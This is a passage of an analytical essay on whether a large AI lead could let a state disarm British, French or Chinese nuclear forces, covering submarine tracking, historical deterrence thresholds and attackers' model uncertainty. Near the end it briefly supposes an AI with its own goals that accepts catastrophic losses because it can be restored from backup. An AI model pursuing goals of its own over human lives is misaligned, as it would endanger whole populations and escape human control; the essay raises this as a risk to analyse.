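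He says mass production is the biggest uncertainty in his argument. Much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is in its workers' habits and has never been written down, so AI has little to learn from. He also accepts that research would eventually have to wait for experiments. A model can design a new sonar in an afternoon, but engineers still have to build it and test it at sea in different seasons and weather.

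But faster research could overturn forecasts like those of Sanchez and Stefanick. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the submarines that the United States is now building goes on its first patrol. At that pace, the 20 years for which Stefanick expects submarines to stay safe would shrink to two. This is a thought experiment, and the paper gives no evidence that research dependent on sea trials could speed up so much.

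Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that AI is unlikely to break nuclear deterrence by any of these routes, because each side would respond to the other's moves, as both sides have since the early Cold War. They make an exception for very fast AI progress, which might not leave a defender time to respond. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are also unsure that AI would break deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple devices that aren't connected to any network, and that people often assume very advanced AI can do anything.

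Pimpale's conclusion requires a large lead in AI as well as fast progress. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that short, China would get the same cheap engineering long before the United States could finish a system that takes two to five years to build. He expects one country to pull further ahead once AI does more of the work of improving AI, which is plausible but has not happened yet.

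### What a defender could build in time

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to four years to build a system for finding submarines and three to five for the missile defences. Thousands of new satellites would be hard to hide, so a defender would probably have a few years' warning. The table compares that warning time with how long the defender's main remedies would take. The times for launchers and new submarines come mainly from Pimpale, and the others are rough estimates based on current programmes.

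| Remedy | Time needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Netting, tunnels and decoys for mobile launchers | Weeks or months for simple versions | Of the three states, only China has such launchers |
| Sending more of the existing submarines to sea | Days or weeks | Crews and repairs limit how long it can last |
| Sensors, drones and decoys to protect submarines near their bases | A few years | Less useful in the open ocean |
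| More warheads and decoys on existing missiles | Several years | No use if the submarine is sunk |
| New submarines | Five to seven years even with very advanced AI | Very expensive, and an attacker's sensors may improve faster |

China could use the quickest remedy, since it already has trucks, tunnels and a large construction industry. Britain and France could not easily do the same, because they have no mobile missiles, far less empty land, and voters who might object to nuclear weapons on public roads.

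The most useful early step for Britain and France would be for each to keep two submarines at sea instead of one. An attacker would then have to follow both, although a sensor that could find one might well find the other. Neither country has enough spare boats to keep two on patrol for long without wearing out its ships and crews. More boats would solve that problem but would arrive too late. France's next class is not due at sea until 2036, even though the programme began long before anyone was worrying about an AI lead.

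Making submarines quieter is getting harder too. *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024) quotes Bryan Clark, a naval expert at the Hudson Institute, as saying that further noise reductions may be possible but are "cost and industrial-base prohibitive". If that is true for the United States, it is probably true for Britain and France, whose shipyards are much smaller.

Protecting the waters near their bases looks more affordable. Stefanick argues that new undersea technology will help defenders more than attackers, because a navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily close to home than across an ocean. His argument is mainly about Russia and China, which keep their missile submarines in defended seas near their coasts. But it also applies to the first part of a British or French patrol, when a drone would have its best chance of starting to follow the submarine. The submarine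 could lead the drone past friendly sensors and warships that would detect the drone. The navy could also play submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers to draw drones away.

Decoys on missiles are probably the cheapest way to counter better defences. Britain and France have been making them for decades, and a decoy costs far less than an interceptor. An attacker with much better AI might learn to recognise existing decoys, and the defender would then need new designs and tests to show that they worked. Pimpale thinks the attacker would win this contest because it could respond to each change faster. That is likely if the attacker only needs new software, but less likely if it needs a new satellite.

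Britain and France could supplement their own AI by buying American models, unless the United States was the attacker, or by downloading the models that some companies publish for anyone to use. A state that lagged in AI would therefore get some of the same savings in engineering, but it would still have fewer factories and a smaller budget to spend in them.

### Which force is most exposed

Britain is the most exposed to submarine detection, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and it normally keeps only one on patrol. If an attacker could follow that submarine and strike the others in port, q would be close to 100 per cent for the whole force. Better missile defence also threatens Britain, though less urgently. Forty warheads are few enough that a superpower could plan to stop most of them, if it can tell them from decoys.

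France has the same weakness at sea, but a fully loaded French submarine carries about twice as many warheads, so defences would have more to stop. France also has nuclear-capable aircraft, so an attacker that had found the submarine would still have to destroy all of these before any took off or dispersed to allied bases.

China is the most exposed to satellites that can track missile trucks and to cheap mass production of weapons. Better submarine detection would change less for China, since it relies little on its noisy submarines. Its mobile missiles are also easier targets for interceptors in orbit than submarine missiles are, because each truck fires only one. Having many silos protects them only while accurate missiles are expensive. If an attacker could build such missiles for a tenth of the present price, hundreds of silos would be a much smaller obstacle. The attacker would still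 need enough warheads for the missiles, and China might fire before they landed.

The likely attacker also differs. China's main nuclear rival, the United States, is one of the two countries that might gain a decisive lead in AI. Britain and France mainly worry about Russia, which Pimpale treats only as a possible target because it has no significant AI industry. Russia would probably need Chinese help or much better technology of its own to find their submarines with AI. China could become a more direct threat to Britain and France. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, said that over 10 to 15 years China could easily take the lead in putting new undersea technology into service. But he expected the greatest effect in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait, far from where British and French submarines patrol.

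## How many surviving warheads an attacker would have to fear

Even an attacker with far better sensors and interceptors would have to allow for a few warheads getting through. Whether that would deter it depends on how much damage its leaders would accept. In the 1960s, men who had served in the same American administrations gave estimates of how many warheads would be enough to deter an attacker, ranging from one bomb to about 400.

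### One bomb or 400

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, gave the lowest figure, one bomb. In a 1969 article, *To Cap the Volcano*, he attacked analysts who described tens of millions of deaths as "acceptable". His main claim was that any real political leader would recognise in advance that bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities was "a catastrophic blunder" (quoted in Boyd, 2016, *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*). He still held this view in 1978, when The Harvard Crimson reported him calling the analysts who set acceptable levels of loss "inhuman".

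Bundy called a related idea "existential deterrence" in *The Bishops and the Bomb*, a 1983 essay in The New York Review of Books. He argued that nuclear weapons deter by existing, because no leader can know what would happen once a war began, and that declared doctrines add little. But he assumed that each superpower would still have very large numbers of weapons after the heaviest possible attack. His essay therefore gives little support to a state that might have one or two warheads left, although existential deterrence sounds like an argument for any force, however small.

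Several other strategists have given figures close to Bundy's. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that a small country with a single thermonuclear bomb would give the Soviet government "much pause" if the bomb was certain to reach Moscow. In a 1946 essay, reprinted in part by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he had written that "a good chance" of retaliation was enough. Boyd also cites three Indian strategists who thought that the ability to destroy five, three or one of China's cities would deter China, and a Chinese general, Pan Zhenqiang, who thought one or two big American cities would be enough to make an attacker hesitate.

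Robert McNamara's Pentagon used a far higher figure. He required American forces to be capable of "assured destruction", meaning they could destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on a later book by two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, gives the standard as destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. It quotes their description of this standard as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted. The table shows Enthoven and Smith's estimates of what different attacks would do.

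| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

On these figures, 200 warheads already met the standard. The figure of 400 comes from McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, in which he said that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Going from 400 to 800 would have cost a great deal and destroyed only another 1 per cent of industry, so 400 was roughly the point at which extra warheads stopped being worth their price. Nobody had shown that Soviet leaders would accept the damage from 200 warheads but not from 400.

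Officials at the time saw that the reasoning was loose. One of them, commenting in 1963 on the Pentagon's missile force plans, predicted that Enthoven would answer criticism by changing the rationale for the figures "without changing the figures", according to a document published by the U.S. State Department. British officials were similarly adjusting their own criteria to fit their submarines.

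The gap is even wider after adjusting for yield, because McNamara was counting one-megaton warheads and a modern British warhead has a yield of roughly 100 kilotons. The area a warhead destroys is proportional to its yield raised to the power of two-thirds, so it takes almost five British warheads to destroy as much area as a one-megaton warhead. Meeting McNamara's figure today would take nearly 1,900 of them, more than the United States has deployed.

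### Why the figures are so far apart

Bundy was describing a leader who could decide not to act, whereas McNamara was deciding which missiles to buy years in advance. McNamara wanted to deter Soviet leaders he did not know, in a crisis that might leave them with no good options. In his 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he wrote that assured destruction had to work even when an enemy's alternatives to nuclear war were so bad that it might otherwise start one. Like China's leaders half a century later, he had good reason to ask for more warheads than deterrence would probably require.

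The Soviet Union also had more to gain from an unanswered attack, because McNamara's forces had to protect Western Europe as well as the United States.

McNamara also seems to have assumed that Soviet leaders could bear much more damage than American ones. In the 1966 memorandum he considered a possible Soviet force that, after an American first strike, could kill up to about 20 million Americans, fewer than 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledged that Moscow might not think this enough to rely on. Yet *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein, 1995) quotes him saying in 1987 that no president would let thirty warheads fall on the United States. He had said earlier that no president would knowingly sacrifice even one, two or three cities. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, he listed blackmail with "one or a few missiles" among the dangers that might justify building missile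 defences.

A government that applies a low threshold to itself and a high one to its enemy will get figures that differ by a factor of hundreds. Leaders' actual thresholds may also differ. Oleg Grinevsky, a former Soviet official, told Lebow and Stein that Stalin feared a few atomic bombs on Moscow would be enough to destroy the communist experiment. If that is right, even a dictator who had killed millions of his own citizens had a fairly low threshold for bombs falling on his capital.

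### What fear of terrorism reveals

Boyd uses the American government's actions to estimate how much damage the country would tolerate. He points out that the United States has spent heavily to prevent a single nuclear explosion by terrorists. It has installed about 1,400 radiation detectors at its own ports, paid to secure nuclear material abroad, and invaded Iraq partly out of fear of an Iraqi bomb. Barack Obama said that one nuclear weapon exploding in a city would devastate the American way of life. Boyd concludes that any state able to explode one bomb in an American city may be able to deter the United States.

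The United States gains nothing from a terrorist attack, so it makes sense to spend a lot to avoid one. That spending is weak evidence of what a president would risk to win a major war, where there is something to gain. Boyd anticipates this objection but answers only that such different attitudes could hardly exist in the same mind. The two attitudes are compatible. People who buy smoke alarms also accept the risk of driving, because it gets them where they want to go.

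Lieber and Press make the opposite objection. Boyd quotes their argument that leaders who start wars often accept worse risks than losing a city, as in 1914 and 1939. The nuclear policy analyst Ward Wilson adds that Japan had already lost dozens of cities to ordinary bombing before Hiroshima without surrendering. Boyd replies that his critics have to go back seventy years for their examples. That is a reasonable reply to Wilson, since Japan lost those cities in a war it was already fighting, and a government deciding whether to start one has much more to lose. It is weaker against Lieber and Press, because the rulers of 1914 chose to start a war, though few of them expected it to be so destructive.

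### The American plan for a first strike in 1961

The Berlin crisis of 1961 was probably the closest any government has come to making this choice with estimates in front of it. Khrushchev had threatened to give East Germany control of the access routes to West Berlin by the end of the year. Carl Kaysen, a member of Kennedy's White House staff, thought the existing war plan, which involved thousands of weapons, was monstrous. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes the alternative he wrote up in September, a limited first strike on the few Soviet intercontinental missiles. Kaysen hoped that sparing Soviet cities would encourage the Soviets to spare American ones.

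A draft memorandum to Kennedy from that October, *Consequences of Thermonuclear War Under Various Conditions of Outbreak* (1961), estimates what might survive such an attack in two cases. In the first, the attack surprises the Soviet forces. In the second, they are on high alert, their bombers have dispersed, and some of their weapons take off before the attack arrives.

| Surviving or already launched | Soviet forces surprised | Soviet forces on alert |
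|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 2 or fewer | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 5 | 45 |
| Heavy bombers | 3 | 40 |
| Medium bombers | 45 | 125 |
| Medium-range missiles | 30 | 80 |
| Americans killed if the Soviets attacked cities | Up to 9 million | 47 million |
| West Europeans killed | 35 million | 64 million |

In the good case, about ten long-range missiles and bombers would have been left to attack the United States. The figure of 9 million applies if their weapons hit the largest cities. Poor targeting might have halved it, and evacuating cities before the slower bombers and submarines arrived might have halved it again, to a little over 2 million. The memorandum concludes that striking first would be much better than letting the Soviet Union strike first, but would carry "grave risks".

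Kennedy did not strike. Boyd reads this as proof that even a tiny surviving force was enough, since American satellites had found only eight Soviet intercontinental missiles and Kennedy still lacked confidence that an attack would destroy them all. But Kaysen's plan was for a war over Berlin, and no such war began. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, eleven days before the date on the memorandum. Kennedy also had a horror of nuclear war. After a July briefing on the likely death tolls, he remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive (2014).

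The estimates also show that a surviving force can deter by threatening the attacker's allies. In the good case, nearly four times as many West Europeans as Americans would have died, and the United States would have lost much of what it was trying to protect.

### Cuba in 1962

A year later the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Lebow and Stein, the United States then had about 3,500 strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union had at most 350 that it could use to attack the United States. Only about 20 of the Soviet warheads were on intercontinental missiles. The missiles were unreliable, and the bombers were vulnerable to American air defences. McNamara recalled a CIA estimate that a Soviet retaliatory attack might deliver thirty warheads. The weapons in Cuba would have added fewer than sixty to the total.

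Bundy and McNamara both said later that American nuclear superiority was useless in the Cuban missile crisis. Bundy explained that if even one Soviet weapon had landed on an American target, "we would all be losers". Lebow and Stein conclude that the crisis supports "finite deterrence", the view that nuclear deterrence is robust and needs only limited forces. Khrushchev had relied on the same idea before the crisis, confident that his smaller arsenal would keep Kennedy from going to war.

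Both men gave these recollections in the 1980s, when they were campaigning for a smaller role for nuclear weapons and had a reason to remember the crisis this way. Kennedy's actions at the time are better evidence. The chance that thirty warheads might arrive made him careful enough to reject an immediate air strike and secretly agree to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. But it did not stop him from blockading Cuba and preparing to invade it, even though he knew this might lead to nuclear war.

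It is also unclear how much of Kennedy's caution was due to Soviet weapons that could reach America. McNamara testified that Kennedy worried mainly about a conventional war, while other advisers remembered that everyone had nuclear war at the back of their mind. Hundreds of shorter-range Soviet missiles also threatened Western Europe. Most importantly, Kennedy could get the missiles out of Cuba by bargaining, so a first strike offered him little that he could not get at less risk.

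Lebow and Stein go further and write that American leaders "never considered a preventive war" in these years, even though they might have destroyed the Soviet Union with relatively small losses. As far as the record shows, Kennedy never considered an unprovoked attack, but papers from 1961 show that his staff studied a first strike for use in a crisis.

### Attacks that did not happen on China and North Korea

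In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China before it had any nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against a strike. He thought that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage, that the United States might not have found every important site, and that China could rebuild. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers told him that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China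 tested one a month later.

In 1964 China could not have delivered a nuclear warhead to any target, yet the United States did not attack its nuclear program. The United States worried that an attack would start a wider war in Asia, damage American reputation, and delay the program by only a few years. These concerns would also have weighed against an attack once China had a small nuclear force.

The Soviet threats against China in 1969 came after Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March. China probably had about 50 warheads by then. Its missiles could reach the Soviet Far East but not Moscow, and its few bombers would have had to get through one of the world's heaviest air defences. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.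 No public document shows how many Chinese warheads Soviet leaders expected to arrive after such an attack, but the number would have been small, and none would have hit the largest Soviet cities.

Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) argues that Chinese leaders at first dismissed the nuclear threats and took them seriously only after learning that Moscow was sounding out other governments. In October they left Beijing, dispersed the armed forces and opened talks on the border. China's small nuclear force therefore did not protect it from coercion. The force may have helped to prevent an attack, but the Soviet Union also risked a long war against some 800 million people. According to Henry Kissinger's memoirs, Richard Nixon had also decided by August that letting China be "smashed" would be against American interests.

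North Korea in 2017 was even weaker relative to its opponent. Outside estimates of its arsenal ranged from about 10 to 60 warheads. It tested two types of intercontinental missile that year, but in January 2018 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it had not yet shown that it had all the parts of a working weapon. The United States also had 44 interceptors to use against any incoming warheads. If Washington had considered only the American mainland, it could reasonably have expected few or no warheads to land there.

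Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and his advisers discussed a limited strike, but he did not order one. North Korea could most easily retaliate against people in South Korea and Japan. In October 2017 the Congressional Research Service reported estimates that 30,000 to 300,000 people could die in the first days of a war in Korea even if the North used only conventional weapons. At about the same time, the Joint Staff told Congress that a ground invasion was the only way to find and destroy every part of the North's nuclear programme with complete certainty.

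Boyd quotes Victor Cha, a former White House official, as having written earlier that the North's arsenal "does not come close to a credible nuclear deterrent" without a proven missile and a warhead small enough to fit it. By January 2018 Cha was publicly opposing a limited strike, partly because about 230,000 Americans lived in South Korea. His change of position fits the view that the damage North Korea could do nearby, much of it without nuclear weapons, mattered most.

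In these episodes, the stronger side might have expected anywhere from zero to several dozen warheads in retaliation, and it never attacked. The cases therefore can't identify a threshold, which would require some governments to have attacked below it and others to have held back above it. They support the more limited claim that a leader with only modest gains at stake did not need to fear hundreds of warheads, or even thirty, to look for an alternative to attacking.

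### Counting crises and threats

Political scientists have also looked for evidence by counting the outcomes of past crises. Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He split them into pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its main aims a little over half the time, and the state with fewer did so about one time in six. Kroenig attributes this to the superior state's willingness to run a higher risk of nuclear war, because it would suffer less in one, so the other side gives way first.

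*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013), reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. They studied about 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and backed the demand with a threat of force. About 20 per cent of the threats by nuclear states succeeded, compared with about 32 per cent of those by states without nuclear weapons. After allowing for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that these weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them would lose the attacker so much support abroad that few governments believe the threat.

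Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Kroenig asked who came out ahead in any crisis between nuclear states, including states that only wanted to keep what they had. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at explicit demands for change, most of them made to states with no nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority might help a government resist demands but do little to help it impose its own.

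Both data sets are also fragile. Kroenig's 52 observations describe 26 pairs, and several pairs come from the same crisis, so they provide much less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would. With so few cases, the results depend heavily on how each one is coded. Kroenig counts Cuba as an American victory, while Lebow and Stein describe a compromise driven by fear on both sides. The historian Francis Gavin argued in a 2014 exchange on these studies that reducing long, tangled crises to wins and losses hides what leaders were thinking. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, David Logan (2022) repeated two leading statistical studies with different measures of nuclear strength and found that the results changed with the measure. He also found that leaders often misjudged the balance or paid attention to things other than warhead totals.

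Lebow and Stein made a rougher test. They asked scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges to the West by seriousness, then compared the results with the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union was most assertive from 1948 to 1952 and from 1959 to 1962, when the United States was far ahead, and somewhat assertive from 1979 to 1982, when the two were about equal. American superiority clearly did not prevent Soviet challenges. Three assertive periods in nearly 40 years are too few to show that weakness made the Soviet Union more aggressive, though Lebow and Stein have good evidence that insecurity was one of Khrushchev's motives in Cuba.

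None of this work can show what happens when one side has almost disarmed the other, because no nuclear state has ever tried to destroy another's arsenal. The studies also count warheads before an attack, so they treat a stockpile of 200 that would shrink to two the same as one that would shrink to 100. At most, Kroenig's result suggests that an attacker with near-perfect counterforce would bargain harder. It does not show how few warheads would have to survive for the attacker to strike instead of bargaining.

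### Attackers that could bear more

An AI-advantaged attacker might have a higher threshold than Kennedy did. The most familiar way to raise that threshold is to protect people. The 1961 memorandum assumed that evacuation could halve American deaths, and McNamara's 1966 options included an expanded civil defence programme alongside interceptors around 25 or 52 cities. If shelters, evacuation and warning cut deaths by three-quarters, the defender would need at least four times as many arriving warheads to threaten as many deaths, and probably more, because the first few warheads go to the biggest cities.

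Civil protection has serious limits, though. Evacuating cities takes days, which would give the defender time to disperse its forces. Permanent shelters give no such warning, but they do not save buildings. The Pentagon studies that Enthoven and Smith described found that American deaths in an all-out exchange would be very high whether missile defences covered no cities, 25 or 52. But shelters would help much more against ten warheads than against several thousand, and a successful first strike is meant to leave the defender with only a few.

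Rapid rebuilding would also make retaliation less damaging to the attacker. If robots and AI systems could replace factories, power stations and housing within a year or two, a leader might see the loss of several industrial centres as temporary, although the people killed could not be replaced. Britain's five-city standard relied on the attacker's fear of falling behind a rival, which an attacker too far ahead to be caught would not have.

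One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an online forum about AI, pointed out that an AI destroyed in an attack could be restored from a backup. An AI that cared only about the long-term outcome might therefore accept the loss of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The author agreed that the size of the lead an attacker needs depends on what it values. The author thought a democratic United States would attack only if it was almost certain to escape a catastrophic response, while an authoritarian government or an AI with its own goals might need a much smaller lead.

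The author also described a danger that does not require an AI to be in charge. Governments protect their citizens partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines did most of that work and leaders were safe, they could more easily gamble with everyone else's lives. The author thought this would lead mainly to more reckless bargaining, with leaders demanding more and backing down less, rather than to deliberate nuclear war.

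This is plausible, but many leaders have already been able to shelter from a nuclear war, and that did not make them indifferent to one. Throughout the Cold War, Soviet leaders had deep bunkers around Moscow and no voters to answer to. They still avoided nuclear war, apparently in part because they wanted a country left to govern. Automation would weaken one reason leaders care about their population, but they would still be attached to their family, home, reputation and nation, and survivors or generals might still overthrow a leader who had let their cities be destroyed.

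An AI lead could also make an attacker easier to hurt. The most advanced AI depends on very large data centres, their power supplies and a handful of plants that make the best chips. These are fixed targets, often far from the middle of a city. A copy of an AI system can survive on a disk in a bunker, but it is useless without chips and electricity to run it. Ten warheads aimed at such sites might destroy the lead that had made the attacker's strike possible, along with much of what the attacker hoped to gain. The attacker could spread its computing over hundreds of smaller sites, as the reader of the essay suggested, though this would cost more and might slow its AI research. Until it did so, a defender could threaten a few targets that mattered even to a ruler who cared nothing for the public.

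### A range for different attackers

The evidence is too thin to support a single figure, but it is good enough to separate three kinds of attacker. The numbers in this table count only warheads that the attacker is fairly sure will explode over its large cities or other targets it values as highly.

| Attacker | Arriving warheads likely to deter |
|---|---|
| Leaders who care about their public and would gain something limited | 1 to 5 |
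| The same leaders, with a very large gain in view, such as permanently removing their main rival | About 10 to 50 |
| Leaders who expect a nuclear attack anyway, or whose goals barely depend on their population | Hundreds, and perhaps no number |

The first row relies on Bundy's judgement, McNamara's remark about one to three cities, and the restraint of much stronger states in crises where they had other options. Its lower end is uncertain because all of those states also had other reasons to hold back. The second row covers the losses that American planners presented to Kennedy in 1961, the thirty warheads McNamara feared in 1962, and most British officials' estimates of how many cities might be enough. The third row is close to McNamara's criterion, which he designed for an enemy that might already see war as its least bad choice.

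If interceptors stop 90 per cent of the warheads the defender fires, the defender needs 10 to 50 surviving warheads to land one to five, and 100 to 500 to land 10 to 50. One British submarine could expect to land about four warheads against such defences, which is within the range of one to five but well short of 10 to 50.

Stored weapons might add to the number that survive. Boyd argues that a government could recover warheads from storage or build a crude bomb from leftover material, then smuggle the weapon in by boat weeks or months later. He puts China's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at about 1.8 tonnes, which would make about 225 devices at the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as enough for one. An attacker could not be sure of destroying all of this plutonium. But the attacker could seize or bomb the workshops, watch the ports, and threaten to destroy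 cities it had so far spared, so enough hidden plutonium for one bomb is worth far less to the defender than one warhead on a submarine.

An attacker that saw only a 5 per cent chance of four warheads arriving would be harder to deter than the table suggests. A cautious leader might still refuse to risk four cities for a limited gain, but one who thought the attack would permanently end a long rivalry could accept the risk.

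## Whether an attacker could trust its own estimate

A leader deciding whether to attack a small nuclear force might hear that the chance of complete success is 99 per cent. That figure would come from a model of the attack, and it would be right only if the model was. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe this problem for all calculations of very unlikely disasters. An expert who calculates a risk has really calculated it on the condition that the argument contains no serious mistake. To get the overall risk, one has to add the case in which it does:

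overall risk = (risk if the model is right × chance that it is right) + (risk if the model is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Suppose that a model gives a 1 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through, but that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 50 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 per cent plus 5 per cent, or 5.9 per cent. If retaliation would do damage of 1,000, the expected damage is 59 rather than 10, which deters any attack that would gain the attacker less than 59.

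Better sensors reduce the model's figure, but they don't necessarily make the model more likely to be right.

| Risk given by the model | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 0% | 5% |

The overall risk can't fall below 5 per cent unless the attacker finds a reason to trust the model more. The damage is also likely to be worse when the model is wrong. If the model is right, any retaliation that gets through will probably be a warhead or two, but if the attacker has been following a decoy, a whole submarine may be free to fire.

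The 10 and 50 per cent are invented, but 10 per cent is not obviously too high for the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations. If each has a 97 per cent chance of being good enough, there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least one fails. They also cite a check of papers in two leading journals that found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, though most came from rounding or copying. An attacker could still pick more convenient numbers, such as 5 per cent for both the chance of a mistake and the risk in that case. The minimum would then fall to 0.25 per cent, and nobody could prove those numbers wrong in advance.

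### An attack that nobody can rehearse

A state can test its missiles and practise following submarines, but it can't try out the whole attack on the enemy's forces to find the mistakes in its model. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber weapons have the same problem. Testing one on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to use a replica, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network.

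*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) showed how much small errors in an attacker's assumptions could matter. It started from the common estimate that a Soviet attack with two warheads on each of America's 1,000 Minuteman silos would destroy about 72 per cent of them, then made each assumption behind that estimate slightly less favourable to the attacker.

| What turns out worse than expected | Silos destroyed |
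|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| Warheads typically miss by 10% more | 66% |
| Missiles are 10% less reliable | 67% |
| Explosions are 25% less powerful | 66% |
| Silos are 20% harder | 68% |
| Dust and debris from the first explosions disrupt the second wave | 65% |
| All of these | 45% |

Tests could not have settled some of these questions. No silo had been exposed to a nuclear explosion, and the Soviet Union flew most of its missile tests over 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Errors shared by every warhead were a particular problem. If 2,000 warheads each miss at random, good and bad luck roughly cancel out, but if unexpected winds push them all in the same direction, the attack provides "only a single trial". With a shared error of about 280 metres on top of the other problems, the attack would have destroyed just 31 per cent of the silos.

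Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 models of nuclear exchanges and found that analysts' estimates of how well counterforce attacks would work varied enormously. He attributed this partly to doubt about how missiles would perform when huge numbers were launched at once and whether the other side would fire on warning.

Better weapons have since removed much of this doubt for silos, as Bunn and Tsipis expected. They calculated that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, the attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some bad luck, because an error of 10 or 20 per cent makes little difference when a weapon is much more accurate than it needs to be. However, greater accuracy does not reduce doubt about where a submarine is.

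The parts of an attack also have to work at the same moment. In 1983 Soviet submarines could have hit American bomber bases before the bombers on alert took off, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. The land-based missiles that could destroy silos would have landed more than 15 minutes later, giving the United States time to launch. If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of success against each of five targets (silos, trucks, submarines, aircraft and command posts), its chance of succeeding against all five is about 95 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance overall, it needs about 99.8 per cent against each.

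This protects China much better than it protects Britain, which usually has only one submarine at sea. An attacker could also rehearse the hardest part by following British patrols for years without firing. But even if it followed 20 patrols in a row without losing contact, its true failure rate could still be nearly 14 per cent, since a rate that high would produce such a run one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, it would have to follow about 300 patrols without losing contact, which would take 150 years at two a year. Counting each day as a separate test would be faster, but the days of one patrol share the same boat, crew and waters, so they are not independent tests. Following a submarine in peacetime also would not show how it would behave in a war.

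### Hidden weapons and false signals

An attacker can't tell a perfectly hidden launcher from one that doesn't exist, because neither leaves any trace in the attacker's data. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers at least knew that their list of missiles was incomplete. General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles, and McNamara's notes of the meeting, on 21 October 1962, add that these were probably no more than 60 per cent of those on the island. Even the best strike Taylor described might therefore have left nearly half of the missiles.

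Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be relied on to remove this kind of doubt, however much data they receive. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains his two reasons. First, some of the data will be false, because sensors fail and enemies plant misleading evidence. An analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing to decide which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't supply one. Second, each new piece of information has to be reconciled with all the rest, and the computing this takes can grow faster than any state can add computers.

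The argument about computing is the weaker of the two. Lin points out that it applies to the worst possible case, and that an approximate answer is often good enough and much easier to compute. Finding one British submarine is hard mainly because the signals are faint, and the search might not require a computer to consider very many possibilities. False data could mislead an attacker no matter how fast its computers were.

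AI could produce much more convincing false data. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) describes software in which one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them, so that both improve. A military could use it to imitate the radar or radio signals of a missile launcher, or to arrange real equipment so that it resembles nothing an analyst would recognise. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, also mentions objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Geist and Blumenthal call systems that plan such deceptions "fog of war machines". They think the hiding side has an advantage, since it can study its own forces in detail while the other side must rely on incomplete and possibly faked observations.

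Successful deception is especially dangerous for an attacker because it raises the attacker's confidence. If the attacker can't find a truck, its calculated chance of success falls. If it then mistakes a decoy for that truck, the calculated chance rises again, even though the truck is still missing. The attacker's model could therefore estimate a risk near zero when the real risk was high.

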